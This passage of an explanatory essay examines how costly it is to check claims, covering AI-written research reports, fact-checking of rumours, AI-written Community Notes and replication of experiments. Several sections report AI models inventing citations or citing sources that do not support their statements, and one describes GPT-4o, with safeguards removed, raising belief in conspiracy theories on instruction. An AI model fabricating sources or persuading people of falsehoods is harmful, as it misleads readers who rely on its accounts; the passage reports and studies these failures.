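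When three models could run the link-checking program while writing, the share of dead links in their answers fell below 1%. The program still couldn't classify 10–20% of links, mostly because websites blocked it or asked for payment. Newer agents seem to need it less. In an August 2026 test on finding scientific articles, five agents, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, invented no citations.

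References without links take more work to check because part of the reference may be real. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) describes a search for invented references in papers on computing education. The researchers checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed that 30, in 14 papers, were invented. One gave the title and venue of a real paper but the wrong authors, all well known in the field. A reader who searched only for the title would have found the paper and assumed the reference was correct.

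Peer reviewers miss many invented references. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them at EMNLP 2025. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) found that at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, cited sources that don't exist. Looking up a title takes perhaps a minute. If each of the 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS 2025 had 50 references, looking them all up would take about 18,000 hours, nearly all of it spent on real references.

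Courts are more likely than someone reading a research report alone to catch invented sources, because the opposing side has a reason to look for them. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York lawyer filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers searched for the cases, couldn't find them and told the judge, who ordered copies and later penalised the lawyer.

### Sources that don't support the claim

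Venkit and colleagues measured claim support in nine AI search and deep research systems, using 303 questions. They had GPT-5 split each answer into statements and compare every statement with every listed source, about 80,000 comparisons in all. Some of the results for deep research systems were:

| System | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Citations that support their statement | One-sided answers to debate questions |
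|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 12.5% | 79.1% | 54.7% |
| Gemini | 53.6% | 50.3% | 80.1% |
| You.com | 74.6% | 72.3% | 63.1% |
| Copilot | 90.2% | 62.1% | 94.8% |
| Perplexity | 97.5% | 58.0% | 63.1% |

The lower rows may be unreliable. Perplexity's reports averaged about six citations, of which three or four (58%) were accurate. Yet if the first column is right, a typical report had almost no relevant statements that were supported. Both can be true only if nearly all the accurate citations belonged to statements that GPT-5 had classed as irrelevant. About 15% of the web pages were also unreadable, often because of paywalls, and statements that relied on them could count as unsupported. GPT-5's verdicts on support also correlated only moderately (0.62) with human annotators' verdicts on 100 comparisons.

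Short answers also contain unsupported claims. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes SourceCheckup, an automatic test that asks for medical answers of two or three sentences with sources. Even with web search, about 30% of GPT-4's statements were unsupported, and nearly half its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Another copy of GPT-4 did the checking, and it agreed with a panel of doctors 88% of the time, according to *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), an early version of the study. Longer reports are almost certain to contain some bad citations. If each of 150 claims independently had a 95% chance of being supported, the chance that all of them were supported would be about 1 in 2,200.

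*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the consulting firm PwC, tested 14 more recent models on a selection of 130 research questions. For the leading companies' models, at least 94% of links worked and over 80% led to a page on the right topic, but only 39–77% of citations supported the claim. A reader who clicks a few links and sees relevant pages could easily conclude that the report is sound.

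Those support scores are probably somewhat too low. The AI judge failed any citation it was uncertain about. A citation at the end of a passage also counted as the source for every uncited sentence before it, so an introductory sentence that needed no source could count as a bad citation.

This doesn't easily explain why claim support fell when the researchers let two models search more. As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suspect that the models mix up facts when they have too much material. Reports with more sources may also contain more sentences that combine several of them, so that no single source supports the whole sentence. Either way, a long list of sources is a poor sign of reliability.

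Some mistakes happen when one AI agent passes notes to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces errors in systems where several agents gather material and another writes the report. In one case, a researcher agent cited a 1992 letter to shareholders of the investment company Berkshire, and the writing agent paraphrased the note but dropped the citation. In another, the report attributed a finding from one World Bank document to a different one. Both statements may well be true, but someone checking the report would have no source for the first and the wrong source for the second.

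Models also answer from memory. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 had to answer questions using scientific documents they were given. Their answers were highly relevant, but much of the content didn't come from the documents they cited. Such an answer may be correct but still slow to check, because the citation doesn't lead to the evidence.

### Experts miss errors too

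Huang and colleagues asked PhD students to check reports on questions from the students' own research areas. The researchers hid test claims among the real ones. They knew the right answer for each test claim, and had made most of them by planting an error in a sentence. The students judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

The students' score of 60.8% is worse than it sounds, because 120 of the 143 test claims were false and rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. Even if the students got all 23 true claims wrong, they must have accepted at least 33 of the 120 planted errors. The score would be different for reports with fewer false claims, so it isn't a general measure of expert accuracy. But it shows that specialists with time, internet access and a financial reason to be careful can miss many errors in their own field.

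The students then went through the claims three more times, each time with the verdict and reasoning of a stronger AI checker in front of them. Their accuracy rose to 90.9%. In one comparison, they kept a correct verdict against a wrong AI one in 13.3% of cases and gave it up in 2.8%, so they weren't simply copying. Rechecking the claims may have helped by itself, and the study had no group that rechecked them without AI. The later rounds took only about a third of the total expert time because the students looked only at claims where they and the AI disagreed.

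### How automatic checkers work

The first widely used checkers split a text into short facts and look up each one. FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, checks facts in AI-written biographies, such as a person's birthplace, against Wikipedia. The score is the share of facts that Wikipedia supports. SAFE, which Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2024, uses Google instead. A language model rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, runs several searches and judges the fact from the snippets in the results. SAFE's verdicts matched those of human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts, and it cost less than a twentieth as much as the annotators. In a sample of 100 disagreements, the researchers judged SAFE correct 76 times.

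This method works badly on research reports. On Huang and colleagues' benchmark, SAFE judged 55.9% of claims correctly, slightly worse than labelling every claim as supported. It recognised only 41% of the supported claims, because the evidence in technical papers is often spread over several pages and doesn't appear in a search snippet.

Their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, does more work on each claim. It reads the whole report for context, then finds and summarises relevant documents. It also checks each document against detailed questions, because a summary may omit a condition that makes the claim false. If the evidence is still too thin, it searches again. Using GPT-4.1, it judged 83.4% of claims correctly at a cost of $1.16 per claim. Checking related claims in groups of ten cut the cost to $0.21 per claim and the accuracy to 76.3%. The comparison with SAFE somewhat favours DeepFact-Eval,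 because DeepFact-Eval's verdicts helped the experts settle the benchmark's answers.

For 150 claims, the full version would cost $174 and, at the same error rate, get about 25 verdicts wrong. At $30 an hour, 62.5 hours of expert time would cost $1,875. AI checking is much cheaper than human checking, but even AI checking could easily cost more than having an agent write the report. These prices date from December 2025.

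Expensive AI models seem to add little when they only have to compare a claim with its source. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested eight AI judges on 624 pairs of claims and citations, many with deliberate errors. One false claim described the Taylor series as a finite sum, although it is infinite in the cited textbook. On claim support, the judges scored between 0.65 and 0.75 on F1, a measure that is 1 only when a judge accepts every good citation and no bad one. The differences were within the margin of error, although the most expensive judge cost about 50 times as much as the cheapest.

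People can judge fairly consistently whether a source supports a claim. In *DEER* (2025), two evaluators who did this for 100 claims had an agreement of 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Leung and colleagues' judges scored 0.58 to 0.70 on the same scale against human-reviewed answers, though their set of claims was built to be difficult.

Some AI checkers accept more claims when they are shown the full report the claims came from. Niwa and colleagues gave models a claim and the passage needed to judge it, then added the full AI answer containing the claim. With the answer added, one small open model, LLM-jp-4, labeled 93% of claims as supported, up from 54%, despite instructions to judge only the claim. Results for the commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, barely changed. All six models were less accurate on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary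 ones, so overall accuracy can overstate how well a checker handles the claims where mistakes matter most.

An imperfect checker can still save people time. *FactReview* (2026) describes a test in which ten graduate students reviewed 36 scientific papers. With a report from an AI checker, they found 9.4 genuine issues per paper in about 25 minutes, including the time spent reading the report and checking the evidence. Without AI, they found 5.6 in about 96 minutes. The AI had prepared its reports in advance, and its model calls cost $3.20 per paper.

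### Short answers, syntheses and omissions

Checking the result of a long search can be easy if the result is short. One question that Zeng and colleagues used asks for a video game from 1992. The first game in its series appeared in a famous book of records, and the fifth was the first with Chinese voices. Finding the game could mean going through dozens of series, but a handful of searches is enough to check a suggested title against the details in the question.

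This made checking a good use of computation. Checking the existing answers with about 100 searches raised GLM-4.5's accuracy by about 9 percentage points, whereas producing more answers and taking the most common one raised it by about 5 points and took about 560 extra searches.

A request such as "How should researchers measure student engagement?" comes with no such list. The agent chooses which methods to discuss and which studies to cite, so the checker has to judge those choices as well as the individual claims. To confirm that surveys are the most common method, the checker has to know how common all the others are. A report can also mislead by leaving out the best study on the subject, even if every sentence is accurate.

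Omissions are hard to measure because someone has to know what the report should have contained. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) measured them against a list of articles on calcium binding that experts had already compiled. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, found 53.7% of the listed articles on average, and between 37% and 74% in individual runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro never found more than 37%. None of the five agents tested invented a citation, so checking that the citations existed would not have revealed the missing articles.

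Without an expert list, a checker has to repeat the search to be confident that nothing important is missing. Some omissions are easier to spot. Venkit and colleagues counted an answer to a debate question as one-sided if it lacked either arguments for or arguments against, which a reader can see without opening the sources. Every deep research system they tested gave one-sided answers more than half the time. Running the agent again is another easy test. If the second run finds an important source that the first missed, the first report was incomplete. If it finds nothing new, the reader has learned less, because both runs may have missed the same paper.

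## Refuting fluent misinformation

Unlike a research report, a rumour on social media often lists no sources that a reader can open, so whoever wants to correct it has to find the evidence from scratch. In January 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini said that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. Bullshit here means talk whose author doesn't care whether it is true. According to The Daily Omnivore's *Brandolini's Law* (2021), Brandolini had been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, a book on the psychology of judgment, and then watched the journalist Marco Travaglio and the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi attack each other on a talk show.

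The complaint is much older. Jonathan Swift wrote in 1710 that "falsehood flies, and truth comes limping after it", though he was describing speed rather than effort. The Russian physicist Sergey Lopatnikov came closer in an anonymous 2005 essay, arguing that if each phrase of a text takes a paragraph to disprove, and each paragraph a section, the whole text becomes practically irrefutable.

### What the refuter has to pay for

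Someone with no duty to be right only has to word a claim. Anyone refuting it has to find out what is true, explain it, and get the explanation to the people who heard the claim.

It takes ten seconds to type the claim that a Canadian think tank ranked the Hong Kong police the sixth most reliable force in the world in 2019. To check it, a fact-checker in Kazakhstan had to find out whether the think tank existed, whether it was a think tank or just a firm registered in Canada, and how it had arrived at the ranking. Writing, editing and publishing the answer took another hour. The search could have taken much longer if there had been no such ranking.

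*The challenges of online fact checking* (2020), a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, draws on interviews with fact-checkers around the world. One of them described finding the source of a claim as half the work. Many also contact the person who made the claim, although this delays publication. Freedom-of-information requests can hold up a check for months, and some governments reply with PDFs thousands of pages long. After the check is drafted, an editor looks for weaknesses in it.

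Refuters also face consequences for their own mistakes, whereas an anonymous account that gets something wrong can simply post something else. In January 2020 the Brazilian organisation Aos Fatos checked a claim that an actress whom President Bolsonaro had chosen as culture secretary was drawing a pension as a military official's daughter. Her name wasn't in the government's database of pensioners, but the database turned out to be incomplete, and Aos Fatos had to withdraw its article and apologise.

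### Whether the factor is ten

Brandolini's claim that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it came from watching television, not from measurement. In the newsletter piece *Brandolini's Law*, Itamar calls the principle a general observation rather than an empirical fact, and prefers the weaker claim that refuting bullshit often takes more energy than creating it.

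Data on how long checks take are poor. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study of corrections on the social network X, says there are no reliable figures for the short notes it examined. It cites reports that checks take hours to days, and sometimes weeks, but assumes 20 minutes to two hours per note for its own estimates. If a false post took one minute to write, a check under that assumption takes 20 to 120 times as long, and a check that fills an eight-hour day takes 480 times as long. A ratio of ten therefore looks too low for a careful check of a quickly written lie.

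An average checking time would hide a lot of variation. The 2020 paper *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* timed volunteers as they checked claims and found two clusters. Volunteers tended to judge some claims quickly on common sense, such as one about a shark swimming on a Houston freeway, while other claims needed a proper investigation. Volunteers who received prepared questions and answers about the claim finished sooner.

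Refuting a false claim can also take much less work than producing it. A mathematician may need ten minutes to find the flaw in a proof that an amateur worked on for ten years. Brandolini's principle is about falsehoods that took little work to produce, and it is much less plausible for elaborate ones.

### Late corrections and missing ones

Professional fact-checking is a small field. Ryan's *2026 census* (2026) counts 437 active projects worldwide and reports that more than 30 stopped posting in 2025, while 10 started. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 organisations. Of these, 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees, and 38.3% had cut staff during the year.

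The best evidence on what such organisations miss comes from the 2022 American midterm elections. In *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*, Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024) started with 135 false, misleading or unsupported rumours that researchers had recorded as they spread on Twitter, then searched Google for fact-checks of each one. Most earlier studies had started with archives of fact-checks, which leave out claims that nobody checked.

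The researchers found fact-checks for 63 of the 135 rumours, or 47%. Even among the 26 that spread unusually fast on their first day, 12 had none. The median fact-check appeared four days after the rumour did, and on average 79% of the posts spreading the rumour had been posted by then. Fact-checks made up less than 1.2% of the conversation about these rumours, and people nearly always shared them with others on their own political side.

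The 47% probably slightly understates the share of rumours that anyone answered, because Wack and colleagues counted only pages that called themselves fact-checks, not ordinary news stories that debunked a rumour. Editors also leave some claims unchecked on purpose. One editor quoted in *Human and technological infrastructures of fact-checking* (2022) worried that checking a post with a single share would only amplify it. This can explain few of the unchecked rumours in 2022, because the list already left out those that had hardly spread.

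Other measurements of delay are less bleak. *Can online attention signals help fact-checkers fact-check?* (2021) found that the first fact-check appeared after a claim had received, on average, 35% of its total attention. That figure covers different claims and measures attention rather than posts. *Specious Sites* (2023), which tracked stories across unreliable news websites, found that fact-checkers often respond around a story's peak but rarely when it first starts to spread.

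### One decisive error

*Brandolini's Law*, an entry in a dictionary of the writer Elliot Temple's philosophy, argues against Brandolini that criticism is generally easier than creation, because one decisive error refutes an idea regardless of how much effort went into it. For example, five good arguments for a bridge design don't help if the bridge will fall down. On this view, people go wrong by imagining that each supporting argument adds points to an idea and that a critic has to cancel them all.

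Temple is right that a refuter can ignore most of what a speaker says. A refuter can also often show that a claim is unsupported without showing that it is false. For example, a statistician can quickly show that a small study is no evidence that attractive parents are more likely than others to have daughters, but establishing that they aren't would take an enormous survey.

The argument doesn't cover the cost of finding the decisive error, which in the Hong Kong case meant tracking down a ranking. It also concerns whether an idea has been refuted, and Brandolini was watching a debate in front of an audience. Believers may never see the refutation, or may see it and not be convinced. Itamar makes the same distinction, noting that changing people's minds often takes extra work after the refutation is done. A rough way to write this is

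cost of correcting a belief = research + explanation + (number of believers × cost of reaching and persuading each)

Temple's point applies to the first two terms. The third term grows with the size of the audience, and the rumour's author faces no comparable burden if other people spread the rumour for free.

A debater can make ten false statements in a minute, and an opponent who needs two minutes to answer each one will run out of time. Over a longer period, though, repetition helps the refuter because, as *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) points out, a single article can answer every repeat of a claim. If a check takes four hours and the claim comes up 200 times, the research works out to 72 seconds per appearance.

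Before Full Fact checks a political debate live, its team compiles its earlier verdicts so it can reuse them. Politicians rarely say anything new, according to Full Fact's *Multitasking, AI tools and 22,785 words of preparation*. By polling day in one election campaign, the compilation had reached 22,785 words. Each live session still takes at least four people. Verdicts also go out of date, since a claim about infection rates that is wrong one week may be right the next. And earlier verdicts don't help if the speaker invents a new claim each time, which AI makes easy.

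### Arguing with believers one at a time

AI could reduce the third term, because a program can hold a separate conversation with every believer. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this in a 2024 study in *Science*. More than 2,000 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it, then discussed it with the model GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the drop was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and judged 127 true and one misleading.

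In follow-up experiments by overlapping teams, the conversations worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers stopped the AI from using facts and evidence. This suggests that many believers respond to a refutation if it deals with their own reasons, which a general article can't do. But the participants had agreed to have the conversation, and outside an experiment someone would first have to persuade believers to take part.

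### Notes written by AI

Community Notes, the correction system on X, solves the problem of reaching a post's readers by putting the correction under the post. Volunteers write short notes with sources, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI programs have been able to propose notes, but people still rate them.

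AI writers took over much of the note writing within months. The news site Indicator calculated that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest AI writer, which X's team built. In June it produced 52% of the notes that X showed. The daily number of visible notes has risen by 86% since AI writers arrived. People still matter, since 30% of posts with a visible note had no AI proposal.

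The notes are faster than professional fact-checks. Half the posts in the largest feed open to AI writers are about three hours old or less when they appear there. R Street Institute found that notes that got a verdict took a median of about six hours to get it, whether they were written by AI or by people. The total is roughly nine hours, compared with four days for professional fact-checks of the 2022 election rumours, though the two sets of claims are very different. Miller and colleagues cite a finding that reposts drop by 46% once a note is attached, but people who saw the post earlier may never see the note.

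Quality comparisons depend on which posts the researchers include. R Street Institute reports that X showed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones between September 2025 and March 2026. But AI writers choose from posts that users have already flagged, while people can write about anything. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, ran an AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with human notes on the same posts. X showed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones, partly because the AI notes usually came later and so collected fewer ratings. When the researchers counted only raters who had judged every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher. Their advantage was largest among political moderates and close to zero on posts about AI-generated content.

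None of these figures measures accuracy directly. Raters say whether a note is helpful, and a correct note that one political side dislikes may never appear. In an earlier study that Miller and colleagues cite, 97% of the notes examined on COVID-19 vaccines were entirely accurate, but that study predates AI writers. The most common complaint about AI notes, some of which corrected jokes, is that they were unnecessary.

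Rating the notes also takes people far more time than the AI needs to write them. R Street Institute found that volunteers gave 304 ratings for every AI note that X showed, and 908 for every human one. Assuming 90 seconds per rating, as R Street did, that is 7.6 hours for each visible AI note and 22.7 for each human one. Much of this time may be unnecessary, since a note can qualify with about ten ratings. X's own AI writer discards most of its drafts to save raters' time. In four weeks it drafted notes on 76,787 posts from the largest feed and submitted notes on 8,981, of which 946 got a visible note.

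People still do most of the research behind the notes. AI writers often cite Reuters, the BBC, Snopes and PolitiFact, so they depend partly on a profession that is losing staff. If fewer reporters look into new rumours, AI writers will have less to cite.

### Cheaper falsehoods

People who spread falsehoods can use the same tools. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 49.6% of organisations called deepfakes and other synthetic media a major challenge and 42.3% called them a moderate one. These figures reflect how fact-checkers see their work and don't measure how many people the fakes convince.

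Costello and colleagues produced more direct evidence in early 2026 by having GPT-4o discuss conspiracy theories with people who were unsure about them. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief in theories it was told to support about as much as it lowered belief in theories it was told to oppose. The standard version was nearly as persuasive. A later corrective conversation reversed the increase in belief, but each misled person needed one. Telling the model to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories, though a propagandist has no reason to give that instruction.

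## Testing new experimental claims

The evidence needed to test a new experimental claim may not exist until somebody runs another experiment, whereas the evidence against a rumour is often already in records that somebody has to find. A scientist can write in an hour that a drug slows tumour growth in mice. To test the claim, a laboratory has to obtain the drug and the tumour cells, inject the mice and wait for the tumours to grow.

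Some tests of a finding don't require new mice. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) calls a finding reproducible if the same analysis of the same data gives the same result. Checking this takes a computer and the original measurements. A finding is robust if other reasonable analyses of the same data also support it. For instance, the drug's benefit might vanish if an analyst included two mice that the original team had excluded. A finding is replicable if new data support it, and getting new data means treating more mice.

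Even a successful repeat can mislead, because it may copy a mistake in the original design. If a drug slows tumours in mice only because it makes them eat less, everyone who follows the same method will see slower growth. A scientist can guard against this by testing the idea in another way. If the drug works by blocking a certain protein, removing the gene for that protein should slow the tumours too.

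### What it takes to repeat an experiment

The best record of what replication costs comes from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020. Its organisers chose 193 experiments from 53 influential papers and paid laboratories to repeat them. They completed only 50 experiments, from 23 papers, at a cost of about $53,000 per experiment. The whole process took an average of 197 weeks:

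| Phase | Average weeks |
|---|---|
| Designing the replication | 30 |
| Peer review of the plan | 19 |
| Preparing the experiments | 12 |
| Running the experiments | 90 |
| Analysing the data and writing up | 24 |
| Peer review of the results | 22 |

Much of the design work was finding out what the original scientists had done. None of the 193 experiments was described fully enough to repeat without asking them. Some descriptions left out how many cells to inject into each mouse. The original scientists were very or extremely helpful for 41% of experiments, but for 32% they gave no help or didn't reply. When asked for details, one laboratory answered that it had used "a standard procedure".

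Materials caused further delays. For 136 experiments, the organisers needed cells, antibodies or other materials that they couldn't buy or get from a public repository. The original scientists were willing to share them for 94 of those experiments. One laboratory agreed to send a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, but the two sides still had no final legal agreement after more than a year, so the replication team recreated the plasmid.

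A complete method may still fail in a new laboratory. In one experiment, the tumour cells were supposed to glow so that the team could see when the disease had advanced far enough to give the drug. The mice became ill, but the team couldn't detect the glow, so it had to select brighter cells and run a pilot study to set a new schedule. Another team needed at least 80% of its cancer cells to carry an added gene, never reached that level and gave up, which left the original claim untested. Of the 76 experiments that laboratories started, 51 needed changes to the agreed plan.

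Random variation adds to the cost because some mice do better than others without any drug. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual standard of statistical significance, an experiment that compares two groups needs roughly

mice per group = 16 ÷ d²

where d is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much mice in the same group vary. If d is 1, 16 mice per group are enough. If d is 0.5, the experiment needs 64. The cancer project aimed for at least an 80% chance of detecting effects as large as the original ones, and its animal experiments used 25% more animals on average than the originals.

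*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports that where the original papers had found an effect, the median effect in the replications was 85% smaller. If the original effects had been accurate, about 87% of the replications should have found a significant effect in the same direction, but only 43% did. When original findings of no effect are included, 46% of the results met at least three of five standards for success.

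A failed replication doesn't prove the original effect was zero. If the true d was 0.15 rather than 1, a proper test would need about 710 mice per group, and a test with 16 would nearly always miss the effect. After four years and $53,000, a laboratory may therefore know only that the effect is probably smaller than the paper said.

People can also disagree about what a result means. In a replication that tested a drug on Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, reviewers of the plan did not object to using somewhat different cell lines from the original study. When the replication found no significant effect, reviewers said the cell lines were a likely reason and asked the team to call the result inconclusive, but the team refused. The reviewers may have been right about the cells, but finding out would take another experiment.

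Replication problems extend beyond cancer biology. The newest large programme, SCORE, covers the social and behavioural sciences and involved 865 researchers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Its replication study, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), tested 274 claims from 164 papers and found a significant result in the original direction for 55% of them. The samples were large enough that a typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect of the original size. The median correlation, which measures how closely two things vary together, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Detecting the smaller correlation takes about six times as many people.

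Some of that drop is expected, because the programme tested only positive findings, and lucky results are more likely to be positive. The success rate also depends heavily on the definition of success, ranging from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen ways of judging the same replications.

### Twenty-five days of LK-99

Physicists can test some claims much faster. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but every known one works only when very cold or under enormous pressure. On 22 July 2023, Sukbae Lee, Ji-Hoon Kim and colleagues posted two papers online about LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen. They claimed it was a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure, and included a recipe and a video of a piece partly levitating over a magnet.

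The recipe for LK-99 used common chemicals. Two of the heating steps take 24 and 48 hours and can run at the same time, and the last takes 5 to 20 hours, so a laboratory can finish the heating in only 53 to 68 hours. Many groups started trying to replicate it at once. Harris (2023) reports in *‘Room-temperature superconductor’ LK-99 fails replication tests* that the recipe also had gaps. Ross Colman, who took part in an attempt in Prague, complained that it didn't give the dimensions of the equipment or mention that the material melts at 925 °C.

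Nine days after the announcement, V. P. S. Awana's group in India posted *Synthesis of possible room temperature superconductor LK-99* (2023), which reported a sample with no sign of superconductivity. By mid-August more than fifteen laboratories had failed to find any. LK-99's supporters could still argue that these laboratories had made the material incorrectly. This objection was reasonable, because a team that included Leslie Schoop of Princeton found at least three different components in a crystal made from the recipe, so two laboratories could follow the same instructions and end up with different samples.

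Researchers settled the matter by testing other explanations for the original measurements. The Korean samples contained copper sulfide as an impurity. On 8 August, Wei Wu, Jianlin Luo and colleagues in Beijing reported that copper sulfide changes structure at about 385 kelvin (112 °C), which makes the resistance of a mixture of LK-99 and copper sulfide drop sharply. Lee's team had seen a sharp drop at about that temperature. Another Beijing group showed that ordinary magnetism could explain the levitation. On 11 August, a group in Germany released *Single crystal synthesis, structure, and magnetism of Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O* (2023), a study of pure LK-99 crystals, which concludes that superconductivity is highly unlikely.

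*Nature* reported on 16 August, 25 days after the announcement, that LK-99 was not a superconductor. *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99* (2023), a slower study from that November, criticises most of the early experiments as hasty but reaches the same conclusion and also attributes the anomalies to copper sulfide.

Colman pointed out that everyone else could have missed a single superconducting grain in one of the original samples. The obvious way to find out was to test those samples. A Korean committee asked for one on 3 August, but Lee's team wanted to wait until a journal had reviewed its paper. The physicist Michael Fuhrer argued that once the measurements have a simple explanation, there is no reason left to believe the extraordinary one. This seems right, because otherwise people who never had the samples would have to rule out every possible grain.

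### Whether testing costs more than the research

Testing LK-99 took far more work than announcing it, but probably less than the research behind it. Lee and Kim started studying the material in 1999. If each spent only a tenth of their time on it, they put in almost five person-years. If fifteen groups of three people each spent three weeks on their tests, they put in about two and a half. On these guesses, testing took about half as much work as the research, and much of the testing was duplicated. A single group would have needed only nine person-weeks.

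Whether checking the cancer experiments costs more than producing them depends on how much of the original work we count. Repeating one experiment may well cost more than running it the first time, because the new team has to reconstruct the method, obtain the materials and often use more animals. But the original scientists also paid for experiments that led nowhere, which the new team can skip, so testing a paper's main experiment probably costs less than the whole original project. This is hard to confirm because laboratories seldom publish what individual experiments cost.

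Experimental claims clearly cost more to check than to produce when nobody did the research properly. If a scientist whose time costs $50 an hour makes up a result in an hour, a $53,000 replication costs about 1,000 times as much as making it up. A reader can't tell from a well-written paper whether the result took an hour or five years to produce.

Errington and colleagues consider $53,000 modest compared with what others may lose by building on a false finding. An institute that studies the nerve disease ALS retested more than 100 potential drugs that had seemed to work in mice, and none worked. Eight of them had already failed in clinical trials that cost millions and involved thousands of people.

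### More ideas than anyone can test

AI makes it much easier to come up with hypotheses. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average and that they spend most of this time on more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. These are the scientists' own impressions, and most of the researchers who ran the survey work for Google, which sells AI.

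Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps less with laboratory work. Codreanu similarly told Gamble, in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), that discovery still depends on tasks that AI may not yet do well. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

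A longer backlog can help a scientist with fifty ideas and time to test five, provided that somebody can recognise the best five. A 2025 study by Chenglei Si, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Diyi Yang suggests that recognising them is difficult. They gave 43 researchers one idea each for an experiment on language models, written either by an expert or by AI. Each researcher spent over 100 hours carrying out the idea and writing a short paper. If a model writes an idea in a minute, a test of 100 hours takes 6,000 times as long. In an earlier study, reviewers had rated AI's ideas as more novel than the experts'. After the ideas were tested, scores fell significantly more for the AI ideas than for the experts'.

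Some AI systems also draw their own conclusions from data. Kosmos, which Edison Scientific released in November 2025, reads papers and analyses a dataset for up to 12 hours, then writes a report. For the company's own evaluation, independent scientists checked 102 statements from these reports and judged 79.4% accurate. The rate was 85.5% for statements based on data analysis and 82.1% for those based on published papers, but only 57.9% for interpretations that combined findings. The sample was small and AI has improved since, but the lower accuracy of interpretations matters because they contain most of what is new. They can also be harder to check, since an interpretation may need a new experiment, while a scientist can check a statement about data by analysing the data again.

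It's unclear how much of this checking scientists do. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists exchanged with ChatGPT. The scientists asked it to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of their requests, and more often for tasks that needed greater expertise. They may also have checked answers outside the chat, which wouldn't appear in the messages.

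### Rerunning published analyses with AI

AI has made the biggest difference to testing claims that rest on existing data and code. Rerunning another scientist's analysis used to take hours of installing old software and repairing broken programs. In CORE-Bench, a test that Princeton researchers released in 2024, AI agents rerun the analyses from 90 papers and answer questions about the results. The best agent at first scored 21% on the hardest version. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 95%, after the researchers corrected grading mistakes.

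*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from 221 tasks based on 54 papers. The researchers removed identifying details from the files so that the agents had to run the analysis instead of recalling the published answer. They conclude that the coding agents Claude Code and Codex are becoming reliable at running established analyses.

Judging whether a paper's findings hold up is harder than running its code. *REPRO-Bench* (2025) had three agents score the reproducibility of social science papers. All three were much more accurate on papers that deserved the top score, but an agent that approved nearly everything would show the same pattern. They also did better with code in R than in Stata, another statistics language. These agents are well over a year old, so their scores are weak evidence of how current agents would perform.

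Newer agents can also test whether a finding is robust. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), agents reran ten studies from a management journal, reproduced the reported results of all ten, and then tried other reasonable analyses of the same data. The median working time was 3.2 hours per paper, and the cost ranged from $28 to $96, with a median of $56. The journal's archive holds more than 400 sets of data and code. Testing 400 at $56 each would cost $22,400, less than half the price of repeating one cancer experiment.

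The perfect reproduction rate is unsurprising because the researchers had picked studies whose main result they could reproduce. They warn that agents make mistakes, and that a result isn't necessarily wrong if it changes under another analysis. Somebody who knows the subject still has to decide which alternative analyses make sense.

### What still needs a laboratory

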